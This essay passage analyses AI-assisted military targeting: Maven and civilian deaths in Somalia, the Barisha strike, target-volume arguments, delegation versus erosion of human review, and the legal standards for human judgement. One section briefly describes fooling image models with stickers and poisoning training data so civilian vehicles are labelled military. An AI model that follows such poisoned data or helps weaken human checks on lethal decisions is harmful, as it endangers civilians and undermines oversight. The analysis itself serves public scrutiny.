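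Another common idea is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Kahn, Holbrook and Tossell all did this, but only to measure changes of mind, and none compared it with showing the advice first. Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot most of the time when its advice differed from their judgement. A first judgement probably helps only if the person has enough information to make one.

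Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. West Point cadets, who are all taught about AI, followed bad advice less often than the public did. Because every cadet gets the training, the study can't separate its effect from other differences between cadets and the public. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults by two of the same researchers, automation bias was strongest among people with some familiarity with AI and weaker among those who knew more, which suggests that a little knowledge can make matters worse. A one-hour introduction for new Maven users might therefore raise their confidence more than their skill.

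Temporarily removing the software may not restore independent judgement either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments outside the military in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They seemed to have learned the AI's mistaken way of classifying. Analysts who spend a year accepting Maven's labels could likewise repeat its systematic errors when they work manually.

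Other proposals are still untested. Tossell and colleagues recommend displaying competing values side by side, because cadets moved one way and then the other when advice arrived in sequence. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues want to study displays that show the AI's confidence. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that judgement is a finite resource, which is a reason to save officers' attention for the decisions that most need it. But someone has to choose those decisions, and if software does it, its mistakes will affect which targets officers examine carefully.

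Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also recommend practising with AI that makes mistakes, and suggest that future experiments use a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. That would be more realistic than one that is right half the time, but still too easy to prepare people for a very accurate system. A trainee who finds an error in every fifth target will keep looking for the next one. Armed forces also need to know whether people catch an error that comes after 200 correct targets, late in a shift, when a commander is waiting for the list.

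## Does AI-assisted targeting spare civilians?

The number of civilians a bombing campaign kills depends on how many strikes there are and how deadly each one is to civilians:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to lower the average number of civilians killed per strike. Many critics doubt this. They also expect the software to increase the number of strikes, which could outweigh any gain in accuracy.

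### The case that it does

People make many of the mistakes that kill civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) looked for the causes of harm in thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software might catch such an error by comparing the pilot's aimpoint with the known positions of friendly troops.

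In April 2018, US personnel watching a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia mistook a woman and a child for a man. The strike that followed killed both, according to a Pentagon investigation that The Intercept (2023) published. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites an air force inquiry that attributed a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 partly to poor video. It also cites a legal argument that the duty to take "constant care" of civilians includes trying to use technology such as AI to inform the people who plan attacks.

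Software could also give people more time for checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make vetting quicker and more accurate. Suppose analysts have 100 hours, and each target takes one hour of gathering records and one hour of looking for signs of civilians. They can vet 50 targets. If software gathers the records, they can make each strike safer by spending two hours looking for civilians around each of the 50, or they can keep to one hour and vet 100 targets without making each strike any safer.

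Software doesn't get tired or frightened, so its assessments might help people under extreme stress. But the crew of the USS Vincennes had a computer's assessment on their screens when they shot down an airliner.

Whether officers use the time they save to protect civilians depends on what they want from the software. Katrina Manson said in an interview reposted by techyes that many of the military operators behind Project Maven wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. According to an Inside Story review of her book, the project's founders mainly wanted to save soldiers and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that speed and scale can make proper precautions impossible, and that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than they test them.

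### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia for over a decade when Maven's image-recognition models arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the US news site The Intercept, used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The table takes the investigation's figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

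| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, the number of deaths from 153 strikes would have been

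153 × (25 ÷ 64) ≈ 60

More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and a higher toll per strike for the other 19.

The increase in harm per strike is less certain than the increase in strikes. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That increase of about 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

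The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2019) cites a retired US general who said that the burden of proof for targeting changed dramatically that year. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Looser rules could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike.

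Strikes were already increasing before Maven could have affected them. Purkiss (2018) reports at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven reached Somalia only near the end of that year. The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months of strict rules with nine months of looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would better separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, though it would leave fewer strikes to compare.

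It is also uncertain which strikes were American. *Back Again* (2023), a study that used Airwars' records, counted 329 likely US strikes in Somalia, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. According to Horn Diplomat, a UN analysis described 74 airstrikes there between January 2016 and October 2017 but classed only 14 as "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces over a slightly longer period, and the baseline is wrong if another country carried out some of those.

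The quality of the reports also varies. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths in incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars considered fairly well sourced. US forces had confirmed only five deaths. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 over just four years, so they probably include some weaker reports.

The published figures don't show which strikes used Maven or how well it worked in them. Manson reports that early models were sometimes less than 10 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, but that developers had first trained them on drone footage from Somalia. They may therefore have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. If commanders there worried less about mistakes, civilian harm could have risen however well the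 software worked.

Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The figures don't show that Maven caused the increase either, and Shabibi acknowledges that firm conclusions are "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven could have lowered the toll per strike while looser rules raised it by more. In its published reply to the investigation, Palantir said that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but it gave no figures.

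### The vehicle at Barisha

Much more is public about Maven's part in the strike that hit the Syrian labourer Barakat and two friends on their way home during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. People had missed the vehicle that Maven detected because, according to Shabibi, US forces had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound, about 300 metres from where Barakat was passing through the village of Barisha. Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died.

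The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, better detection may have led to two civilians' deaths, because without Maven they might have driven past unnoticed. But a commander has good reason during a raid to want every nearby vehicle detected, in case it is carrying fighters. Detecting more vehicles protects civilians only if someone can also find out who is in them.

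### When every strike is lawful

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* that civilians could be worse off even if software made no mistakes and armies attacked only lawful targets. Their reason is that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. They call the greatest harm the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm an army actually does a "floor". Soldiers may stay below the ceiling out of compassion, in the hope of reconciliation after the war, or for no clear reason.

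Armies have also stayed below it because they couldn't find enough targets. To show how AI might change this, Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Over a year, the AI system would produce

50 × 365 = 18,250

targets, or about 180 times as many. If the army attacked all of them, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by 99.5 per cent just to keep the total the same.

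The proportionality rule doesn't limit total civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. A strike expected to kill two civilians may be lawful if it destroys an important launcher. Ten thousand such strikes could all pass the test and together kill 20,000 civilians.

Israel's experience partly supports the argument. In earlier conflicts its air force ran out of targets after a few weeks, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. An interviewee in Responsible Statecraft says that AI removed this limit in Gaza and let the military pursue junior operatives it would previously have left alone because killing them achieved little.

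Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object more strongly to autonomous weapons than to decision-support systems. They argue that a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds leaves nobody free to spare one, whereas an officer using a decision-support system can still refuse. They accept that autonomous weapons might one day obey the law so much better than people that using them would be justified. An officer's freedom to refuse, however, may not replace the restraint that came from having few targets. An officer who used to receive two proposed targets a week and now receives 50 a day would have to refuse nearly all of them to keep the number of strikes the same.

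Shereshevsky suggests, among other remedies, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The threshold would rule strikes out, whereas the preset limits in Gaza reportedly served as permission to strike. States would have to agree on what "high-value" means. Shereshevsky also warns that the other side might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

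### Would a determined army have destroyed as much anyway?

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the restraint argument is theoretical. A government that wants to destroy a city can find the buildings without software. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, suggests that the destruction in Gaza might have been the same without AI, but adds that this is impossible to know. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* rejects the claim that Israel caused more civilian casualties simply because it could, and stresses the military situation after the attack of 7 October. Shany and Shereshevsky list vengeance, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians as other possible causes of the high toll.

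*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Gaza's buildings were damaged or destroyed, although many of the individual strikes were called "precise". This is equally consistent with the restraint argument, in which many separately justified strikes add up to devastation, and with the reply, since a government set on destroying Gaza could have produced the same result.

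The reply is most convincing when an army is willing to bomb without approving individual targets. If its rules require an approved target for every strike, it can't strike faster than its staff approve them, and software that speeds up their work could increase the bombing. A shortage of bombs can also limit strikes. One Israeli intelligence officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped mainly to save bombs. When bombs are scarce, a longer target list affects which places an army attacks more than how many. The restraint argument therefore applies best to a well-supplied army that follows its own approval rules.

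The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI worsened existing failures but was not the original cause of the civilian toll. That is plausible for Gaza, where commanders had already accepted high civilian casualties and software gave them more targets.

### What data would settle the question?

Armed forces may not have the necessary records themselves. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped identify the targets of a series of US strikes. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes of this kind. When later asked about the use of AI, Central Command said it "did not know".

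For each strike, researchers would need to know whether software had found the target, ranked it or played no part, and how long people spent checking it. They would also need the forecast of civilian deaths, the rules in force at the time and the findings of a later investigation. Records of rejected targets matter too, because a count of the dead doesn't include the children saved when software warns staff about a school and they cancel the strike.

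To tell whether AI-assisted targeting spares civilians, researchers would have to compare similar strikes. US forces reportedly use AI mostly for moving or newly found targets, which may be riskier for civilians than fixed sites that analysts have studied for years. Comparing all AI-assisted strikes with all others could make the software look more dangerous than it is.

It would help if the software reached some regions before others. Suppose commanders loosen the rules everywhere, and civilian deaths per strike rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in a region without the software, but only from 0.4 to 0.5 in a region that has just received it. The estimated effect of the software is

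(0.5 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.4) = −0.1

or one death fewer for every ten strikes, even though strikes became deadlier in both regions. The estimate is sound only if the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Somalia's figures can't support this calculation without a comparable region that didn't have Maven.

Testing the restraint argument would require records of what limited the number of strikes, especially during software outages. If strikes fell whenever the targeting software was down, even though aircraft and bombs were available, that would suggest the software had been increasing the bombing.

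Military records would also need checking against investigations on the ground. After the El Buur strike, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. Until it admitted the deaths of the woman and child a year later, its records would have shown a perfectly accurate strike.

The Pentagon can produce better information when Congress requires it. In a report to Congress, it acknowledged that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

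## What moves lethal decisions toward machines, and what slows this?

Lethal decisions can move toward machines in two ways. In *delegation*, commanders give weapons the authority to attack targets that no person has approved. In *erosion*, a person still approves every attack, but the approval doesn't matter much because that person has too little time or information, or too little freedom to refuse.

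Either could happen at the warehouse. A commander would be delegating by sending a drone to circle overhead for an hour and attack any launcher that drives out. Erosion would occur if the warehouse were number 212 on a list of 400 targets due by noon, and an officer approved the list without opening the entries.

### Telling delegation from erosion

Delegating a lethal decision to a machine leaves evidence, such as an order, a software setting or code in a drone's wreckage. Such delegation has probably happened a few times already. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats as established cases the drones that reportedly killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine in 2024 and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in 2026. However, the account of the soldiers' deaths comes from a single drone maker.

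Delegation could also happen in a headquarters. Command software might detect a launcher, pick the nearest drone and order it to attack, even if the drone could not choose a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should itself count as an autonomous weapon, and expects it to work without a human operator "soon". In the Ukrainian and Russian drone units the paper describes, a commander still decides whether to attack.

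Erosion is harder to detect because the written procedure stays the same. One test is whether reviewers reject wrong targets more often than sound ones. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and two teams each reject 10. The first team rejects eight wrong targets and two sound ones. The second rejects one wrong target and nine sound ones, which is what random selection would produce on average. Both teams could report that they reject one target in ten. Nobody has published the figures needed to run this test on the reviewers who used Maven or Lavender.

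Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that software affects which information commanders see first, which options look credible and how long they have to think, so that judgement risks becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective".

Witnesses similarly warned members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The hearing's official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or a software company, so the hearing was a poor test of how either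 would answer the warning.

Jamming is the best-documented pressure toward delegating lethal decisions to machines, because a pilot who has lost contact with a drone cannot approve its strikes. Several other pressures would remain even if every radio link worked.

### Rivals' speed

*The Autonomous Battlefield*, a March 2026 essay, predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Its reasoning is that if two forces spot each other at the same moment, the one that shoots first usually wins, and a person takes longer to decide than a computer.

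How much time a military saves by removing human approval depends on how much of the delay approval causes. Suppose a launcher stops for ten minutes to fire and then drives into a tunnel. Finding it and passing on its position takes three minutes, approval takes 90 seconds and the drone's flight takes six minutes, so the drone arrives 30 seconds late. Removing the approval would get the drone there in time, but so would basing it a quarter closer, which also saves 90 seconds.

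Human approval becomes the main obstacle when only seconds are available, as when a missile is about to hit a ship or drones are fighting other drones. Paul Scharre has argued that in many other uses, people could keep authorising targets without adding much delay, because they would not also have to steer the weapon. ARI, a US policy group, quotes him in a paper urging Congress to regulate autonomous weapons. The need for speed therefore supports delegating the decision to machines in fairly few cases. Elsewhere it is more likely to erode human review, because a commander who wants to go faster can cut a ten-minute review to one minute without abolishing it.

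Fear of a rival can also lead countries to remove human approval. Two countries might both prefer a world in which people approve every attack, but each might still drop the requirement if it believed the other was about to, to avoid being the only one that waits. CSIS's paper shows how uncertain that belief can be. It says that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", and gives this as a reason for the United States to start experimenting now. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the case for urgency depends on the second.

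### More targets than reviewers

A small shortage of reviewers can cause a large delay. Suppose 20 reviewers spend 24 minutes on each target, so that together they clear 50 an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour, 120 targets are waiting after a 12-hour shift, and a new one at the back of the queue waits

120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 hours

By then a launcher has gone. The easiest remedy is to cut each review from 24 minutes to 20, which is enough to get through all 60 targets. The cut looks harmless, and nobody has given up any authority. But if better software then proposes 120 targets an hour, reviews fall to ten minutes, and further increases would shorten them again.

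This pressure erodes human checks, and the strongest evidence comes from Gaza. Israeli officers said that the military had reduced the required check on suspected junior militants to confirming that the person was male. The evidence from Iran is weaker. ARI says, reasonably, that it is unclear whether analysts there had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations properly, but it did not find that they failed to.

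A headquarters can also choose not to attack the surplus targets. The queue is a problem only if commanders want to attack everything on the list, so Marijan partly blames armed forces that measure success by the speed and scale of targeting.

### Smaller staffs

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for US headquarters to replace their roughly 200-year-old staff system with smaller teams supported by AI. It argues that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes, and that large central staffs are vulnerable to Chinese missiles and cyberattacks.

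A smaller staff has fewer people who might object. If three reviewers each catch half of the wrong targets, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all of them is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or about one in eight. With one reviewer, half get through. The loss is smaller if the three rely on the same information, as reviewers may have done at Minab.

There is little direct evidence that staff cuts have weakened reviews of AI-proposed targets. The XVIII Airborne Corps did its targeting with 20 people, but this was in exercises. In September 2026 Hegseth announced he would cut 20 per cent of generals and admirals, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026). The announcement doesn't establish that any of those officers approve targets or that AI would take over their work.

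Staff cuts could also make the erosion of human review hard to reverse. ARI points out that armed forces come to depend on the systems they field. A headquarters that has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 cannot return to manual review if it discovers a fault in the software.

### One operator for many drones

CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS calls software "the only way out" of the need for so many people.

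Much of that labour has nothing to do with the decision to attack. Software that flies the drone and monitors jamming could reduce the crew while the commander still decides whether to attack. Pressure to automate that decision arises only when one person has to supervise several drones.

Suppose an operator supervises ten, and each needs 30 seconds of attention at some random moment during a ten-minute attack. That is only five minutes of work in total. But for any one drone, the chance that none of the other nine needs the operator within 30 seconds of the same moment is about

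(1 − 60 ÷ 600)⁹ = 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

So roughly six drones in ten would have to compete for the operator's attention. The software designer must decide what a drone does when it gets no answer. It could circle and wait, which drains its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down. It could attack unless the operator objects, which is delegation. If the operator clears the queue by glancing at each picture for five seconds, the result is erosion.

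CSIS expects armies to move people away from the front and eventually "onto the loop rather than in it", so this pressure could well lead armies to delegate lethal decisions to machines. So far, most of the evidence is about plans. Ukrainian companies that coordinate groups of drones say a person still approves each strike.

### Machines checking machines

When people can't check every target, other software can do some of the checking. Maven now does this for US Central Command by flagging buildings that may be in civilian use. CSIS also describes companies building tools to trace how a model reached a decision and to let commanders define good performance before they deploy the model.

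Such tools could improve human review by directing attention to the doubtful cases, but they could also weaken it if reviewers stop examining the cases the software passes. Over time, an armed force might notice that its reviewers almost never disagree with two programs that agree with each other, conclude that it no longer needs the reviewers, and delegate the decision to the software. This path is plausible, but no armed force is publicly known to have removed a human check for this reason.

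Agreement between two programs is least reassuring when an enemy is trying to deceive them. ARI describes an experiment in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign. A second program trained on similar images might make the same mistake, while a person would still see a stop sign. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that a model consistently labels civilian vehicles as military ones. A person might notice the error in a clear picture, but not if they saw only a label and coordinates.

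### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building an organisation to buy and use far more drones and robots. Hegseth told Congress on 29 April 2026 that a command for autonomous warfare was coming, according to DefenseScoop (2026). At the time, he meant a smaller body within an existing command. U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, had just created its own separate command, according to its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

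The Senate Armed Services Committee then advanced a more ambitious plan for a command led by a four-star officer, the highest rank in regular use. *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the Pentagon put nearly all its drone programmes under one office about three weeks later. The founding memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, gives that office authority over purchasing and technical standards.

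On 30 September, Hegseth proposed a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy equipment and use it in operations. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) gives its target date as 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each armed service will also set up its own command under AutoWarCom.

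A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare all this. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. On 30 November they issued a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published two days later. It set these deadlines:

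| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate its first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't arrive in time. The phrase refers to an organisation's powers, and nothing in the published account connects it with letting weapons choose targets.

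No public document says what authority the command will have over lethal force. The powers described so far cover money, purchasing, staff and careers. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and to "deliver persistent combat power". The second phrase could mean carrying out strikes or equipping other commands to do so. Many of the systems will presumably be remotely controlled, despite the command's name.

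The command is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more of these weapons, but weak evidence that it has decided to let them attack without approval. Proposed funding supports the same conclusion. CSIS reports a request of about $54 billion for the 2027 financial year for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with $225 million. That is about 240 times its initial funding. If the forces use even part of that money to buy drones faster than they can train operators, each operator will have more drones to supervise.

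Critics expect less testing as well. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose is to "cut out the oversight" that autonomous systems need. Hegseth says the goal is to adapt as quickly as Ukraine has. Both could be right, because some of the procedures that slow purchasing also catch faults.

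### Why commanders might keep the decision

A commander who lets a weapon choose its own targets is still responsible for what it hits. The Cipher Brief's *autonomy on the battlefield* accepts this, but says a commander might take the risk because autonomous systems can keep constant pressure on an enemy without tiring and can fight where people would probably die. The risk of blame therefore slows the use of these weapons, but a commander who expects to lose without them may accept that risk.

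Blame also extends beyond the commander. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing US troops. He warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American use of their bases or airspace, and that an enemy might trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

Armed forces have taken control back from machines after accidents. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until a person readied them. Ten days later, a Patriot battery still shot down an F/A-18, because the officer in charge had readied the launchers without knowing or remembering that this would let the system fire.

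Unreliable software also slows adoption by itself. According to ARI, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven was of little use for tracking refugees' movements because its training images came from Afghanistan and the Middle East. The remedy was to collect satellite images of Ukraine and train the models on them. As software improves, unreliability slows adoption less, but blame slows it as much as before.

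Some officers think AI makes human judgement more important. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, rejects the idea that software ran the campaign against Iran. He writes that analysts verified the intelligence, lawyers reviewed it and commanders made the final decision, and that army doctrine leaves commanders the final authority to approve targets. He concludes that AI intensified "human responsibility to judge, restrain, and decide at machine speed".

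This is a good argument against the claim that delegation took place in Iran, and no public evidence contradicts it. It is less reassuring about erosion, because doctrine can't show how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target. Fecteau himself fears that people increasingly "validate model logic" when they should challenge it.

His argument can even help explain erosion. As software proposes more targets, people have to make more proportionality judgements, but the number able to make them may stay the same or fall.

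### Where automation is easiest to justify

The case for automatic fire is strongest for defences such as the Phalanx, where waiting for a person to decide could mean losing the ship. The weapon searches for one kind of target, in a small area, for a short time, and usually far from civilians. Refusing to automate such defences would also lead to deaths, so requiring a human decision is not necessarily safer. Interceptor drones that hunt Shahed drones share some of these features.

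Protecting one's own troops is a broader argument, but much of it supports remote control rather than letting machines decide when to fire. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E that Iran shot down on 2 April 2026. Rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed aircraft would have had no crew to rescue, even if someone at a distant base had approved every shot. The aircraft would need to make that decision itself only if it had to attack after losing contact with the base.

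ARI calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy and also the most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weapon if it picks the wrong target. A narrow exception for ship defence might also spread to other uses. ARI cites research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who found that decades of automated air defence had gradually accustomed armed forces to having operators merely confirm the machine's decisions.

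To limit this, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that cannot wait that long. The five-second figure is based partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. In less than about three seconds people understand very little, and after about seven their understanding improves more slowly.

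ARI's five-second minimum pause is hard to defend as a safeguard, even by ARI's own reasoning. Its paper says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. It gives the Tornado shootdown as an example, although the British inquiry found that the crew that fired had about a minute. ARI accepts that the minimum would only make judgement possible, and that operators would also need training and a display that explains the recommendation. The pause might help a gunner who can see that a figure in the doorway is holding a camera, but an officer who needs to find out whether a naval building has become a school would need far longer.

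## What do law and policy require of the human?

ARI's proposed five-second pause would be a new kind of rule, because the law of war sets no minimum time for a decision. States wrote that law with human commanders in mind, and it doesn't mention software. Lawyers disagree about whether it requires a person to decide on every attack.

### Does each attack need a human decision?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest statement of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States and Israel never joined it, though they accept many of its rules as binding custom. The treaty places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people. It doesn't specify how many decisions they must make, or how close to the strike they must make them.

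On one reading, the law requires only that the result be lawful. The US government argues that the law places duties on people rather than on weapons, and that a commander can fulfil those duties when activating a weapon. The commander who sends a drone to circle the warehouse for an hour would then be making one decision for every launcher it attacks, and would need good grounds to expect all those attacks to be lawful.

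Human Rights Watch takes a stricter view in its briefing on military AI, arguing that the law requires context-dependent judgements and therefore presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information and time to make them. Whether destroying a launcher justifies the risk to a family depends on who is nearby when the drone dives, which the commander can't know an hour earlier.

The duty to call off an attack when the facts change supports the stricter view, because somebody has to notice the change. But that duty can be hard to meet with ordinary weapons too. A ship's crew that fires a cruise missile at a building an hour's flight away may be unable to see children arriving there, yet few lawyers consider such missiles unlawful for that reason. Much depends on how far the situation could change between the last human decision and the impact. It may hardly change in an hour over open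 sea but could change in a minute beside a school. Even a government that cares only about results would therefore struggle to defend sending the drone to circle near the school when children are leaving for home.

Campaigners and many states want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It is meant to rule out approvals that involve no real decision, but people who use the phrase disagree about what it requires. Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of targeting software to stay within what its users can mentally handle. That standard would probably prohibit the 72 seconds per decision implied by the US Army's hopes for Maven, at least when the target is a building and nobody can see inside.

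### Relying on software that nobody can inspect

Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, as in two cases that did not involve software. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. The destruction turned out to be unnecessary, but the judges accepted that he had honestly believed Soviet troops were about to follow him. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

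Commanders already rely on sources they can't inspect, such as informants and analysts they have never met. This is reasonable if the source has been right before in similar conditions and nothing suggests a problem now. By the same reasoning, a commander who can't explain how an image model works could still rely on it if tests had measured its error rate in the terrain and season where it is being used. A commander with only the manufacturer's assurance would have a much weaker defence. So would a commander who knew that Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy came from staff checking only for links to Hamas, but treated it as the chance that a man was a fighter.

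Human Rights Watch warns that users may have no way to notice unreliable output. Each officer might then act reasonably on the information provided, even though the armed force was using software that nobody had tested properly. Human Rights Watch therefore places much of the duty before use, when forces must test a system, because an attacker who can't anticipate its effects can't limit them. It also argues that a force that adopts AI to move faster can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping checks.

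The reasonable-commander test would apply to the Minab strike whether or not AI contributed. If senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data, as CNN's sources said, those warnings were part of the information available to them.

A commander who fails the test has not necessarily committed a crime. War crimes prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some courts. An officer who sincerely trusted a bad recommendation might therefore escape conviction even if the attack put their country in breach of the law.

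### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The updated text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase "designed to allow" mainly applies to designers. A weapon could meet the requirement by giving operators a clear picture and a button to stop the attack, even if their unit later told them to approve every attack. Other clauses partly address this problem by requiring the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement, and commanders to use each weapon in line with its design and approval.

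In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that "judgment over the use of force" covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't have to mean approving each target, so a commander who chooses the area and hour for a drone's search has exercised judgment in this sense.

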